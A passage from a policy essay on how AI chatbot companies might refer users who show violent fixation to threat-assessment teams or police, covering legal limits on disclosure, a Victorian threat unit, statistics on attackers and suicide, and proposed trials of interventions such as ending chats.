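Handing over a case is difficult, though. The company may know a user's email address and rough location but not his school or employer, and most teams accept only cases about people from their own institution. Also, if the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, its emergency exception allows disclosure only to government bodies. A public university's team could then probably receive a conversation, but a private employer's could not unless the user had consented. And if a police officer sits on the team, sending it a conversation is effectively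 reporting it to the police.

A regional public unit would solve some of these problems. The Australian state of Victoria opened one in 2018, staffed by police and mental-health workers, that takes people with all kinds of grievances, not only those fixated on public figures. A clinician at such a unit could read a company's report first and decide whether officers need to go. The number of cases would probably be manageable. The example company sent 9,648 users worldwide to its investigators each year, and if 3% were in Canada, that country would get about 290 cases. A government could reasonably ask the chatbot companies to pay for the staff.

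### Determined and ambivalent attackers

Someone determined to kill can get around most of these steps. If Claude refuses to help him, he can try Perplexity, and if every company's chatbot refuses, he can use a search engine or run a model on his own computer. He can also ignore a helpline number and decline to name a trusted contact. Only a team or the police could physically stop him from reaching his victims, so the milder steps are no reason to delay a referral once a case reaches the threshold.

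Many attackers are less determined than that, at least at first. In the FBI's 2018 study of 63 active shooters, 48% had been suicidal at some time before the attack. Of those whose planning time the FBI could determine, 77% had planned for at least a week. The accused Florida State gunman's logs allegedly contain months of suicidal messages before any question about a shooting. If Trusted Contact, a safeguard designed only for suicide, had existed then and he had signed up, it might have reached him long before any reviewer could have called him an imminent danger to others.

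Research on suicide shows that an interruption can have a lasting effect. In 1978 the psychologist Richard Seiden followed up 515 people who had been stopped from jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge, some of them decades earlier, and found that more than 90% had not gone on to kill themselves. But a suicidal crisis often passes in hours or days, while a grievance can last for months, and the Tumbler Ridge shooter wrote about violence for most of a year. Ending a chat is therefore more likely to help someone in sudden despair than someone who has long hated his classmates and needs people to see him regularly.

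Companies could test the milder steps much more easily than referrals to the police. When software detected a fixation on violence, a company could choose at random whether to end the chat, end it with an offer of live support, or continue it with stricter limits. Staff would still assess every case for referral in the same way. Attacks would be far too rare to compare, but within a few weeks the company would know which users in each group had returned to the subject, opened a second account or spoken to a counsellor.
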